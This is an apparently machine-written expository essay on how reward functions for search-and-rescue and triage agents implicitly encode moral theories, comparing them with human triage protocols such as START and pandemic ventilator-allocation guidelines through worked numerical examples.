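# Reward functions for triage and rescue agents and the moral theories they encode

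## Triage, reward functions and the moral theories they can express

Triage is the sorting of injured or ill people by priority when help cannot reach all of them in time. Paramedics do it at the scene of a train crash, and hospital doctors do it when patients outnumber beds. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, more than ten people competed for each intensive care bed in some regions of Italy, and Meier (2022) reports in *Systemising triage* that staff had to choose among them before anyone could draft a protocol. Every such decision depends on medical facts, such as a patient's chance of survival with and without treatment, but those facts alone do not determine who is treated first. Someone must also decide whether the person in most danger goes ahead of the person whom treatment would help most, or whether two people go ahead of one.

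Researchers now train robots and computer programs to decide whom to search for first, where to drop supplies and whom to carry out. Many use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (the program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from numerical scores. A formula called the reward function produces the scores. The designer of a rescue agent must assign a number to each victim found, and usually also to each minute lost or robot damaged. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, point out that designers commonly set such numbers by hand and tune them until the agent behaves as intended. After training, these numbers set the agent's priorities, as a triage rule does in a hospital.

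### From reward to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. For a rescuer on a grid map, the state might list its own square, the squares and injuries of the victims, and the time elapsed. The actions might be to move one square or to treat a victim on its current square. Outcomes are partly random, since a corridor may collapse or a patient may die before the rescuer arrives. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state records them. A designer who wants to penalise an agent for neglecting one district all week must therefore include a tally of past visits in the state.

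A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole run, and reinforcement learning uses the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. If γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. If γ = 0.99, in Murphy's illustration, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

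Because chance affects every run, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Murphy observes that this makes reinforcement learning an instance of what decision theorists call maximising expected utility.

How the agent learns depends on the method. In Q-learning, which Rigley and colleagues used for simulated drones that drop aid in a disaster area, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it moves this estimate part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state s′. Over many runs, the reward at a victim's location raises the estimates for earlier and earlier steps on the paths that lead there.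 In each state, the trained agent takes the action with the highest Q.

These numbers are the only way to represent a victim's importance to the agent. If two victims bring the same reward for the same effort, the trained agent may go to either, even if a bystander would object. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, so 10 points for a victim is high or low only relative to the points for everything else.

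The reward for a single step also doesn't determine whether the step was a good one. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish two senses of "good". An action is locally good if its own reward is positive, and globally good if it belongs to the best policy. If a robot loses a point for stepping through smoke, the step is locally bad, but it is globally good if a victim worth 10 points lies behind the smoke.

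### Theories of who comes first

Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice produces the most total well-being. A benefit of a given size counts the same for a stranger as for a friend, and for someone badly off as for someone doing well. Utilitarians can disagree about what to add up. In triage, the options include lives, years of life and quality of life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as giving extra weight to gains and losses that affect people at lower levels of well-being. A prioritarian applies a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's well-being, then adds up the results. If the function is the square root and well-being runs from 0 to 100, lifting someone from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the moral total, while lifting someone from 75 to 100 adds only about 1.3.

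Egalitarians hold that equality between people, in chances or in outcomes, matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) distinguishes distributive egalitarianism, which is about equal shares of some good, from relational egalitarianism, which is about a society without hierarchy or domination. Triage mostly raises the distributive question. If the better-off lose something and nobody gains, an egalitarian must count the narrower gap between people as an improvement in one respect, while a prioritarian sees only a loss, because prioritarians look at how badly off each person is in absolute terms.

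The maximin rule is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. It resembles an extreme prioritarianism, because any gain to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to any number of better-off people. A prioritarian with a milder weighting function would favor the better-off people if there were enough of them.

A lottery is a procedure that can implement more than one moral theory. When people have equal claims and help cannot reach all of them, a random draw gives each the same chance, and Meier notes that it therefore seems the most egalitarian way to allocate help. Meier also quotes a complaint from the political theorist Peter Stone that lotteries "prevent decisions from being made on the basis of reasons". This complaint is strongest when there are good medical reasons to treat one patient first, and much weaker when the patients are alike.

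### Chances and outcomes

Each of these views can judge a choice ex ante, by the chances people have before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the outcomes themselves. Suppose two patients, Ana and Ben, each need the only dose of a drug. Whoever gets it ends up with a well-being of 100, and the other dies, which counts as 0. A doctor can give the dose to Ana or toss a coin for it. The coin makes no difference ex post, because one patient lives and one dies either way, but it does ex ante, because it gives each patient an even chance when Ben would otherwise have none.

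The prioritarian formula gives different answers depending on where the square root is applied. An ex post prioritarian applies it to the final outcomes. Giving the dose to Ana is worth √100 + √0 = 10, and tossing a coin is also worth 10, since the total is 10 whoever wins. An ex ante prioritarian applies it to the value of each person's prospect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* explain. With the coin, Ana and Ben each expect 50, and √50 + √50 is about 14.1, so the ex ante prioritarian tosses the coin. For a utilitarian, the order of operations doesn't matter, because the sum of the expectations equals the expectation of the sum, which is 100 for both options.

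Standard reinforcement learning takes the ex post view. The expected reward of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. An agent whose reward depends only on outcomes therefore cannot expect more reward from tossing a coin than from choosing the better outcome, and if the outcomes tie, it gains nothing from the toss. To make the agent value a fair chance for its own sake, the designer has to make the reward depend on the chances themselves.

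The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem helps explain why utilitarianism is a natural fit for such agents. Suppose an agent ranks risky choices by their expected value, as reinforcement learning agents do, and always prefers a choice that improves someone's prospects and worsens no one's. Then its ranking must, roughly, be by the sum of individual well-being, perhaps with a different weight for each person, provided that expected value is also the right measure of how good each person's prospects are. Prioritarians must give up one of these two suppositions. Those who judge ex post may turn down a gamble that would improve everyone's expected well-being, and those who judge ex ante no longer rank choices by expected moral value. A reward designer who wants something other than a weighted sum of well-being faces the same choice.

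### What it means to encode a theory

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the thesis that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this precise by treating a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on finite histories, where a history is the record of a run from beginning to end. A reward function is then a compact way to write down such a ranking. It ranks histories by their return and probability distributions over histories by their expected return.

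Reward functions and moral theories both rank outcomes, so one can compare their rankings. A reward function encodes a moral theory over a range of situations if it ranks the possible outcomes in those situations as the theory does. Anyone who accepts the theory would then endorse the choices of an agent that has learned to maximise the reward.

The designer need not have intended this or thought about ethics at all. Somebody who writes "one point per victim" may only have wanted a program that trains quickly. Most of the pandemic guidelines Meier examined likewise recommended criteria without any ethical justification, and Meier worked back from the criteria to the theories of justice that would support them. A reward function can be analysed the same way, and in one way more easily, since it has no vague wording. Some researchers start from the theory instead. *Reinforcement Learning Under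 Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes two methods of training an agent that divides its confidence among several ethical theories. Experiments in simple simulated environments showed that such uncertainty can curb the extreme behaviour that follows from commitment to one theory. One difficulty in this work was how to trade off reward functions that share no common scale.

An agent that ranks options as a moral theory does may not be following that theory, because other theories may rank them the same way. For example, if one site has a single victim and another has two, all with the same injuries and prospects, a utilitarian and a prioritarian would both send the rescuer to the two. An agent that goes there could be following either theory. Only cases where the theories disagree can distinguish them.

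A reward function can also encode a ranking that no sane theory supports. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early toy problem by Abel and colleagues called "Cake or Death", in which an agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It can act at once or ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 point in the state where baking is right, and killing earns 3 in the state where killing is right. Abel and colleagues were pleased that the best policy is to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that, in the state where killing earns 3 points, the reward function makes killing three people the morally best act. They allow that the example may have been a joke, but training would work the same way if it were serious.

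Some moral theories are harder to express as reward functions than others. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that putting numbers on outcomes tends to align with consequentialism, the family of views (including utilitarianism) on which only consequences make an act right or wrong. The thesis uses the example of a robot that must carry a package over a narrow bridge. The robot might knock people off the bridge, and it might come across people who have already fallen into the river and will drown without help. Suppose a designer subtracts 10 points for knocking someone off and adds 15 for a rescue. The agent then gains 5 points by pushing one person into the water to reach another. Someone who thinks that one must never push an innocent person off a bridge would reject that trade-off whatever the two values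 were.

A designer can get close to such a prohibition by making the penalty for pushing larger than any total reward the agent could earn, so the link with consequentialism is only a tendency. Dargasz prefers to handle prohibitions outside the reward function. The agent in the thesis has a separate reasoning unit, which infers obligations from facts such as "there is a person in the water" and ranks them when they conflict. A prohibition blocks the forbidden action, and the agent learns by reinforcement how to carry out a rescue.

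### Two sites and one rescuer

A small numerical example illustrates these differences. An earthquake has trapped one badly injured person at a site called North and two people with lighter injuries at a site called South. A single rescuer can reach only one site in time.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People trapped | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of survival if nobody comes | 0.2 | 0.6 each |
| Chance of survival if the rescuer comes | 0.7 | 0.9 each |
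| Distance from the rescuer | 5 steps | 10 steps |

Let γ = 1 and let each step have zero reward, so that the return is the reward on arrival. The two policies worth comparing are then going to North and going to South.

Suppose first that the designer uses a counting reward, which gives the same number of points, here 1, for each person reached. Going to North earns 1 point and going to South earns 2, so the trained agent goes to South.

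Now suppose the designer adds a severity weight, a multiplier that increases the reward for reaching a more badly injured person. The weight is 3 for the person at North and 1 for each person at South. Reaching North now earns 3 points and reaching South earns 2, so the agent goes to North. The earthquake, the victims and the learning method are the same as before, but because one number in the reward function has changed, the people at South are left waiting instead of the person at North.

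A human rescuer who chose North could say that the larger number of people at South was a reason to go there, but that the worse injury at North was a stronger reason. The agent has only 3 and 2 to compare. Knoks and Slavkovik call it strange that a single reward lets an act be good in only one respect, whereas people ordinarily weigh several. The 3 could equally stand for the victim's youth, or for a designer's guess that went uncorrected because the agent trained well. Neither reward depends on the survival chances or the distances in the table.

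## What human triage rules ask for

Ambulance services and hospitals have written rules for choices like the one between North and South in the two-site example. A designer who wants a rescue agent to act like a good paramedic would start from these rules, but they differ on which site the rescuer should go to.

### START and its four colours

Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START) is a protocol for first responders at a mass-casualty incident. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the responder first asks everyone who can walk to go to a designated area, and these people get green tags. The responder then checks the others one at a time. If a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe gets a red tag, and someone who still does not breathe gets a black one. Casualties who were already breathing get a red tag if they take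 more than 30 breaths a minute, have no pulse at the wrist (or if colour takes more than two seconds to return to a pressed fingernail), or cannot follow a simple command. Everyone else gets a yellow tag.

The colours mostly stand for how long a person can wait. The *START Adult Triage Algorithm* on CHEMM, a US government site on chemical emergencies, defines green casualties as those unlikely to get worse over days. Yellow casualties have serious injuries but should remain stable for several hours. Red casualties need attention within minutes, or an hour at most. Black casualties are "expectant", meaning they will probably die because of their injuries, the level of care available, or both, and should get pain relief and palliative care.

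Priority rises with severity from green to red, then drops to nothing for black. The drop makes sense if priority depends on how much treatment would help, since treatment changes little for people who will recover or die anyway. On this view, whether someone is beyond saving depends partly on the hospital, so the same chest wound might be red on an ordinary evening and black after an earthquake. START, however, tags people black if they don't breathe once their airway is open, regardless of how many ambulances are available.

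A patient mistakenly tagged black can die as a result. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) describes a remedy from START's training material, meant for responders with less experience than the emergency physicians and surgeons who usually do triage in hospitals. These responders could give a blue tag, which ranks between red and yellow, to patients they would otherwise tag black. Patients who look close to death would then be treated before people with significant injuries who can wait, and a mistaken judgment would lower a patient's priority only slightly.

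The tests for a red tag cover breathing, circulation and consciousness, so they can miss an emergency that affects none of these. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* (Phattharapornjaroen, Khorram-Manesh and colleagues, 2026) compared another simple tool of this kind with ambulance crews' routine triage of 301 patients. In Poland, where the crews used START, the two methods gave the same result for all 100 patients. In Saudi Arabia, where the crews used a five-level Canadian scale, the tool rated 7 of their 20 red patients as yellow. One of the seven had a dangerous complication of diabetes and another was bleeding in the gut, but none had trouble breathing. The researchers did not follow the patients to find out which rating was right. They also knew the crews' decisions when they applied the tool, which probably inflated the agreement.

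### Sickest first or most lives

Hospital emergency departments sort patients every day, under milder conditions. *Emergency department triage* (Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier, 2011) compares several five-level scales that set a maximum wait for each level. On the Australasian scale, patients who need resuscitation are seen immediately, those at the next level wait up to 10 minutes, and the least urgent wait up to two hours. The Manchester scale, which British hospitals use, allows four hours for the least urgent. There is no black category, since everyone who stays will eventually be seen. Utilitarians and prioritarians would both accept treating the sickest first under these conditions, because it may save the life of someone having a heart attack while making someone with a sprained ankle wait an afternoon.

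When some patients will never get treatment, the aim of triage shifts from the individual to the group, according to Moskop and Iserson, and triage officers try to save as many people as they can. A patient whom surgeons could save only with a great deal of time and blood may have to wait so that they can save several others. Evacuating a hospital can reverse the normal order. After Hurricane Katrina, staff often evacuated walking patients first and those who depended on intensive care last. Armies sometimes treat the lightly wounded first to get them back into combat, a rule that serves a military goal rather than a medical one.

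Unlike START, the Sacco Triage Method calculates the order of patients that maximises the expected number of survivors with the available resources. Aacharya and colleagues describe how it scores each patient's breathing rate, pulse and movement, adjusts for age, and converts the score into a probability of survival.

Suppose that in the two-site example the person at North meets the criteria for a red tag and the two people at South are yellow. START puts red before yellow, so the rescuer goes to North, and an emergency nurse would agree. The expected number of survivors is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.9 if the rescuer goes to North and 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0 if the rescuer goes to South, so a rule that maximises survivors chooses South instead. Putting red before yellow works as a shortcut to saving the most lives when yellow patients can wait for the next ambulance, but there is no next ambulance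 in this example.

### Who gets the ventilator

Pandemic planners have to allocate scarce ventilators, which patients may need for days or weeks while new patients keep arriving. Several plans rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* describes as a score from 0 to 24 that adds up how badly six organ systems are failing.

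Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, explain the influential *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) from the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law. Doctors first exclude patients who will die almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, then give the rest a SOFA score. Patients with a low score are red and get ventilators first, and those who score from 8 to 11 are yellow. Those with little chance of survival are blue and get other care, while those who don't need a ventilator are green. Red means nearly the opposite of what it means in START, because the least sick of the patients who need a ventilator get one first.

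The Task Force considered only whether patients would survive the present illness. It excluded quality of life and long-term survival because it thought judgements about them were open to bias. It also rejected old age as a criterion and gave no priority to health workers. A lottery decides between patients with equal prospects, except that a child may go before an adult because the public strongly favours protecting children. The Task Force rejected first come, first served because poorer people may lack transport and some minority patients may delay seeking care out of distrust. Ties could be common, since in a simulation with real patients' records, a rule based on SOFA alone put the vast majority in the top group.

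*Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) adds other illness and age to the triage criteria. It gives each patient points, and the patient with the lowest total goes first.

| | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 8 or less | 9–11 | 12–14 | over 14 |
| Other illness | | | death likely within a year | |
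| Age (only to break ties) | 0–49 | 50–69 | 70–84 | 85 or over |

One worked case compares a 45-year-old with a SOFA score of 15 and a 74-year-old with a score of 7 and cancer that will probably be fatal within a year. The first patient has 4 points. The second has 1 for SOFA and 3 for the cancer, so they tie, and the younger patient gets priority. In another case, a 52-year-old with a SOFA score of 10 comes before a 24-year-old with a score of 13, because age only breaks ties. Under this scoring, expected death within a year counts as much as the difference between the best and worst SOFA bands.

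The Maryland team ignored milder illnesses because poor people and people of colour have more of them, partly through worse access to care, and counting them would have disadvantaged these patients twice. The age bands favour younger people because they have had less of life, but the team put everyone under 50 in one band to avoid ranking children above the parents they depend on. It also noted that deaths in this group cause the most hardship to dependants, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that social worth should play no part.

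Pennsylvania's interim guidelines of 2020 aimed to save both lives and years of life. According to Law360, they added 2 points to a patient's SOFA points if the patient would probably die within five years, or 4 if within one year, and subtracted points for pregnant patients and key workers. The Pennsylvania Department of Health said the guidelines prohibited discrimination by age or disability. A five-year horizon can still count against older and disabled patients, because they are more likely to have illnesses that would kill them within that time. FOX43 reported that Disability Rights Pennsylvania objected to the horizon for this reason.

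All these rules favour patients who are likely to survive with treatment, who are not always the patients treatment helps most. If the rescuer in the two-site example had to choose between the person at North and one of the people at South, a rule like New York's would favour the one at South, whose chance of survival with help is 0.9 rather than 0.7. But help adds 0.5 to the chance of survival at North and only 0.3 at South. The distinction hardly matters for ventilators because, as Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues point out, a patient who truly needs one will probably die without it, so nearly all of the patient's chance of survival comes from the treatment. People under rubble often have some chance of surviving without help, so a rescue agent that used a ventilator rule would favour people who need its help less.

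### What guideline writers and practitioners endorse

Meier traced COVID-19 guidelines from 13 national bodies and the Italian intensive-care society back to theories of justice. Earlier comparisons had found only a conflict between utilitarian and egalitarian values. Meier also found libertarianism, which stresses individual choice, and communitarianism, which stresses what people and their community owe each other.

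| Theory | Criteria that Meier assigns to it | Bodies that lean towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Most lives, years or quality of life; priority for health workers who can return to work | British, Canadian, Pakistani and Southern African bodies; Italy's intensive-care society |
| Egalitarian | Lotteries; a fair share of years for everyone | Austrian, German and Spanish bodies; Italy's bioethics committee |
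| Libertarian | First come, first served; the right to refuse treatment; past conduct | Swiss academy |
| Communitarian | Thanks for past service; greatest need | Australian and New Zealand, Irish, Pakistani and Swedish bodies |

The Belgian committee's position is near the middle. The two Italian bodies disagreed about age. The bioethics committee rejected it as a criterion, while the intensive-care doctors thought an age limit might become necessary. Only the Canadian guidelines recommended lotteries, and they did so only for patients with similar prognoses. The Swedish guidelines were the only ones to make need a criterion in its own right, giving priority to the most seriously ill patients if treatment can help them.

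Priority for nurses appears under both utilitarianism and communitarianism. Utilitarians want the nurse back at work, while communitarians want to honour the risk the nurse took. Only the communitarian reason would give priority to a nurse who will survive but never work again.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. Meier calls first come, first served libertarian because people have some control over when they arrive and where they live. Moskop and Iserson treat it as the rule a believer in equal chances would presumably adopt, and New York's Task Force rejected it as unfair to the poor. The Swedish rule on need would suit a prioritarian at least as well as a communitarian, but Meier's scheme has no separate category for prioritarians. Meier's classification is convincing evidence that guideline writers drew on more than one theory, but weaker evidence of which theory any of them held.

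For *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage* (2021), Ghanbari, Ardalan and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Iran in 2017: 21 clinicians with experience of disaster triage, five medical ethicists and four clerics. All 30 put urgent need first. More than half said that a patient's chance of survival should count, and more than half thought age was a reasonable way to choose between patients with similar needs, usually in favour of children. Nearly half wanted triage officers to consider what the patient would require, because giving priority to someone who needs a neurosurgeon doesn't help in a town without one.

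Beyond that, opinions differed. Some participants would favour vulnerable people, including the elderly as well as children, which can conflict with saving the most years of life. One anaesthetist would "surely" choose a father of five or six over a single man. Several accepted first come, first served or a lottery as a last resort, and a cleric cited an Islamic rule that lots can settle any difficult decision. The researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts, and 27 of the 30 participants were men, so the proportions are weak evidence about Iranian clinicians in general. The interviews do show that experienced people can hold several of these principles at once.

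Professionals and the public may disagree about whom triage should put first. Moskop and Iserson cite the ethicist Robert Veatch, who argued that professionals tend to favour saving the most lives, while the public would rather help the sickest.

### Withdrawing treatment that has begun

So far the choice has been about whom to start treating. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, about 85 volunteers from Massachusetts General Hospital found decisions about patients already in their care harder. In *Repeat Triage in Disaster Relief*, Eyal, Firth and colleagues (2012) call these decisions repeat triage and describe three kinds.

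In the first, surgeons open the dressing on a child's broken leg and find the foot infected and open to the bone. Trying to save the foot would take hours of surgery and then close nursing, and many others are waiting for operations to save a life or a limb. In the second, a hospital is full and a newly paraplegic patient is stable enough to leave. The local facility can do very little for paraplegics, and the patient will almost certainly develop bedsores or infections that could be fatal. In the third, a patient still cannot breathe unaided 14 hours after an operation and is attached to the only anaesthesia machine. Nobody else can have surgery until it is free.

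Eyal and colleagues think patients already being treated deserve some extra priority over the people outside. If only the number of survivors mattered, the team would compare everyone as if they had all just arrived. The paper gives five reasons for the extra priority. First, doctors know existing patients' prognosis better, and moving people in and out wastes time. Second, existing patients have placed their trust in the team. Third, they arrived first. Fourth, taking treatment away may count as actively harming them, and it overrides their wishes more seriously than not offering it would. Fifth, abandoning a patient can violate a doctor's integrity and wear out the staff.

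A utilitarian can accept the first reason and part of the last, since both help to save lives. The other reasons would still apply even if continuing to treat the patient saved slightly fewer people. Eyal and colleagues call the extra priority "moderate" but don't specify its size. A rescue agent would need a specific number, and its state would have to record who is already being treated.

Guidelines differ on when doctors may withdraw a ventilator. Meier distinguishes non-comparative withdrawal, which depends only on how the patient is doing, from comparative withdrawal, in which a stable patient can lose the ventilator to someone with a better prognosis. The British Medical Association allows comparative withdrawal, while New York's Task Force forbids comparisons between patients. Under the New York rules, doctors reassess each ventilated patient after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient coded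 red who is improving keeps the ventilator regardless of who is waiting. Han and Koch caution that these intervals suit influenza better than COVID-19, because COVID-19 patients typically needed 10 to 14 days on a ventilator.

The Maryland team held 15 public forums with 324 participants before it wrote its rules. Experts in the field consider withholding and withdrawing treatment ethically equivalent, but many participants did not. The team still allowed withdrawal but advised great caution. Without withdrawal, the first patients to arrive would occupy every ventilator, and later patients would have no chance of getting one, however good their prospects.

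### Is disaster triage utilitarian?

Many writers consider triage utilitarian, and Moskop and Iserson quote one who states that "the rationale for triage is utilitarianism". The black tag, the Sacco method and New York's ranking by survival fit this view because they direct care to where it should save the most people. Britain's comparative withdrawal also fits, as does priority for key workers, provided they recover in time to help others.

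Other triage rules fit utilitarianism badly. In a 1994 statement on disasters, quoted in Karadag and Hakan's *Ethical Dilemmas in Disaster Medicine* (2012), the World Medical Association tells doctors to set priorities that save the most lives. It permits them not to persist in treating patients who are "beyond emergency care", as long as they show these patients compassion and relieve their pain. It also tells them to consider only medical status, which a utilitarian could not accept as a basic principle. If saving an injured surgeon today means that ten more people live tomorrow, a utilitarian has to count the surgeon's profession, and also the children of the father whom the Iranian anaesthetist would have chosen. The Association asks doctors to save the most lives within a limit, much as Dargasz's robot pursues its reward only through actions that its separate reasoning unit permits.

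New York's refusal to compare ventilated patients is another such limit. So is the extra priority for existing patients, to the extent that it reduces the number of lives saved. Sweden's emphasis on need goes further, because the Swedish council states that solidarity always takes precedence over cost-effectiveness. Lotteries between patients with equal prospects aren't evidence either way, because they don't reduce the number of lives saved and a utilitarian has no reason to oppose them or insist on them.

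The University of Pittsburgh changed the stated aim of its model policy for hospitals during the pandemic. University of Pittsburgh (2020) appealed to the greatest good for the greatest number and ranked patients from 1 to 8 by their chance of leaving hospital alive and by whether their life expectancy was severely limited. University of Pittsburgh (2021) gave two aims, saving as many lives as possible and equitable access to care, and distinguished the policy from frameworks that only maximise total health.

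A utilitarian can try to justify the limits by their consequences. Triage officers have minutes to decide and cannot investigate who has dependants, and if they tried, they might act on prejudice or lose the public's trust. A ban on non-medical criteria might therefore produce the best results overall. This argument is plausible for a paramedic at a roadside but less so for a computer that already holds everyone's records, and someone who would keep the ban for the computer too has another reason for it.

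Followers of the philosopher John Rawls have tried to justify the same rules with a different theory. Moskop and Iserson discuss Gerald Winslow's argument, which applies Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Winslow argued that such people would most want to avoid death, and would therefore give priority to patients whom doctors can save without using a disproportionate share of the supplies. Moskop and Iserson object that the worst-off people in a disaster are those most likely to die, so maximin, the rule that favors the worst-off, would treat black-tagged patients first even if more people died in total.

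Some critics of disaster triage dispute its premise that resources are scarce. Karadag and Hakan cite Sztajnkrycer and colleagues, who found that resources seldom run short in events that the public regards as disasters. When resources are sufficient, a responder who switches to disaster rules leaves people to die without saving anyone else, and a utilitarian would object as strongly as anyone.

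## Rewards that count people

For n victims, a counting reward is a sum of ones and zeros:

R = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if a chosen event has happened to victim i by the end of the run, and 0 otherwise. The event might be detection, the rescuer's arrival, tagging, treatment or rescue. The agent usually receives each point when the event first happens. If every sighting earned a point, the agent could collect points by looking at the same victim repeatedly, so the state normally records which victims have already counted.

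The formula has no term for injury, age or prospects. The designer still has to choose which event changes a person's value from 0 to 1, and this choice can matter more than it seems. Adding the values together is also a moral commitment, since it implies that two people always outweigh one.

### Counting detections

Detecting a victim is the earliest event a designer can count. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test a planning method on a robot that searches an unfamiliar building while mapping it and tracking its own position. Each room may contain a victim. The robot earns the same reward, R₀, for each victim it identifies by scanning a place it has not yet checked. Smaller terms reward driving towards the nearest unchecked place where a victim is likely, and penalise speed, turning and facing the wrong way.

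The robot does not know where the victims are, so the planner uses expected rewards. If a room holds a victim with probability 0.9, a reliable scan there is worth 0.9 R₀, three times as much as a scan of a room where the probability is 0.3. In the run that Lee and colleagues illustrate, the robot with the new planner drives fairly directly from one likely room to the next. The task ends with identification, so the robot gets the same reward for finding a victim who is bleeding to death as for finding one who could wait until tomorrow.

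A drone that looks for a single missing person in open country can use the same idea. *Recurrent Auto-Encoders for Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue Planning* (Ewers, Anderson and Thomson, 2025) describes a drone that has a map of where the person is likely to be. At each step the drone earns a reward proportional to the probability that the person is on the ground it has newly seen, which is in effect an expected number of detections. It loses points for a step that adds almost no probability, and this steers it away from unlikely places. The flight is too short to see everything, and over more than 2,000 flights the best trained drone covered 20% of the total probability on average, against 12% for an older planning method.

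A drone searching for one missing person doesn't have to choose whom to look for first. If two hikers were missing and the designer added their probability maps together, the drone would tend to look first for the hiker who had left a route plan, because that hiker's probability would be concentrated in a small area while the other's would be spread thinly over the hills.

In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate reward to train a robot to search simulated buildings in which fire spreads through rooms and corridors. The main tests have six stationary victims.

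| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The team detects a new victim | +10 |
| The team has detected every victim | +50 |
| Share of the open floor explored by the end | up to +50 |
| Each step | −0.005 |
| Collision with a wall | −0.1 |
| Collision with a victim | −1 |

Another term rewards each gain in coverage as it happens. Its discounted total is the same for every complete run, so it helps the robot learn without changing which policy is best.

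The bonus for finding everyone makes the sixth victim worth 60 points, while the first five are worth 10 each, so the reward is not a pure count. Suppose one search plan is certain to find five victims, while another is equally likely to find six or four. Both find five on average, so they would tie under a pure count. Leaving the other terms aside, the safe plan earns 50 points under this reward and the gamble earns 75 on average (110 or 40). The robot should therefore gamble, although a bad outcome would leave one more person undetected than the safe plan.

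In these training runs, fire never kills a victim, so the robot has no reason to look first for people close to the flames. Only the tiny penalty per step and the discount factor encourage it to hurry.

Over 250 test maps, the trained robot found 77% of the victims on average and hit walls or victims about 118 times per run. If all the collisions were with walls, the penalties would total about 12 points, slightly more than the reward for one victim. A conventional planner that replanned its next few moves at every step found 95% of the victims, although its objective included no term for victims and mainly rewarded seeing new ground. The trained robot's poor results are therefore a failure of learning and do not show that a reward per victim is a bad guide to finding people.

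A team can search faster and still rescue fewer people. In a separate experiment, Dimša and colleagues used conventional planners to run teams of four robots, with only one robot in each team able to lead people out. Teams explored faster when a central supervisor assigned tasks, but they rescued an average of 2.21 of the ten victims, compared with 2.83 without the supervisor. The experiment does not establish why, but a designer who measured only exploration would have chosen the team that rescued fewer people.

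### People who are easy to find

When time is short and there is always somewhere else to search, an agent that maximises detections does well to pick the places with the most expected detections per step. As a rule of thumb, a place is worth

n × p / d

where n is the number of people there, p is the probability that the sensors pick up each of them, and d is the number of steps it takes to get there. The agent will therefore tend to favour people who are close by, people in groups and people who are easy to sense.

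In the two-site example, North has one person 5 steps away and South has two people 10 steps away. With equally good sensing, the two sites tie at 0.2 people per step. Now suppose the person at North lies under concrete, where the sensors would detect them with probability 0.4, while the people at South are in the open, where the probability is 0.9 for each person. North is then worth 0.08 detections per step and South 0.18, although nobody's injuries or prospects have changed.

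Real sensors create the same effect. The PA-SaR robot senses victims only within three cells and in a clear line of sight, so one step through the door of a crowded room can earn 30 points, while finding three people in separate cupboards takes far longer. A person waving from a roof is easier to detect than one lying unconscious beneath it. Responders who follow START also begin with the easy cases when they call the walking wounded to one area, but they do this so they can turn to everyone else. An agent rewarded for detection could earn most of its points from the walking wounded and run out of time before it reached the rest.

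This bias disappears if the agent has time to find everyone before anyone's condition worsens. It is also partly defensible, since rescuers can't help victims until someone finds them, and a quick count of the easy cases tells an incident commander how many ambulances to send. This defence weakens as the disaster grows relative to the time available.

### Counting tags

After finding victims, responders assess them and attach coloured tags. *Factorized Deep Q-Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Victim Tagging* (Cardei and Doryab, 2025) gives a team of simulated responders the goal of tagging everyone as fast as possible. Strictly, this goal depends only on when the last victim gets a tag. A team that tags 99 people in the first minute and the hundredth in the tenth does no better than a team that tags all 100 steadily over ten minutes.

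The training reward is closer to a count. Each responder loses 1 point per step and earns a bonus for each tag. The bonus has a base value that starts at 30 points and falls by half a point every ten steps, and it grows by a tenth of that base value for every victim the team has already tagged. It does not depend on how badly hurt the victim is. The agents' state also leaves out injuries. It contains only rough distances, what each responder is doing, and which victims have a tag or a responder on the way, so these agents could not have learned to visit the most badly injured first even with a different reward.

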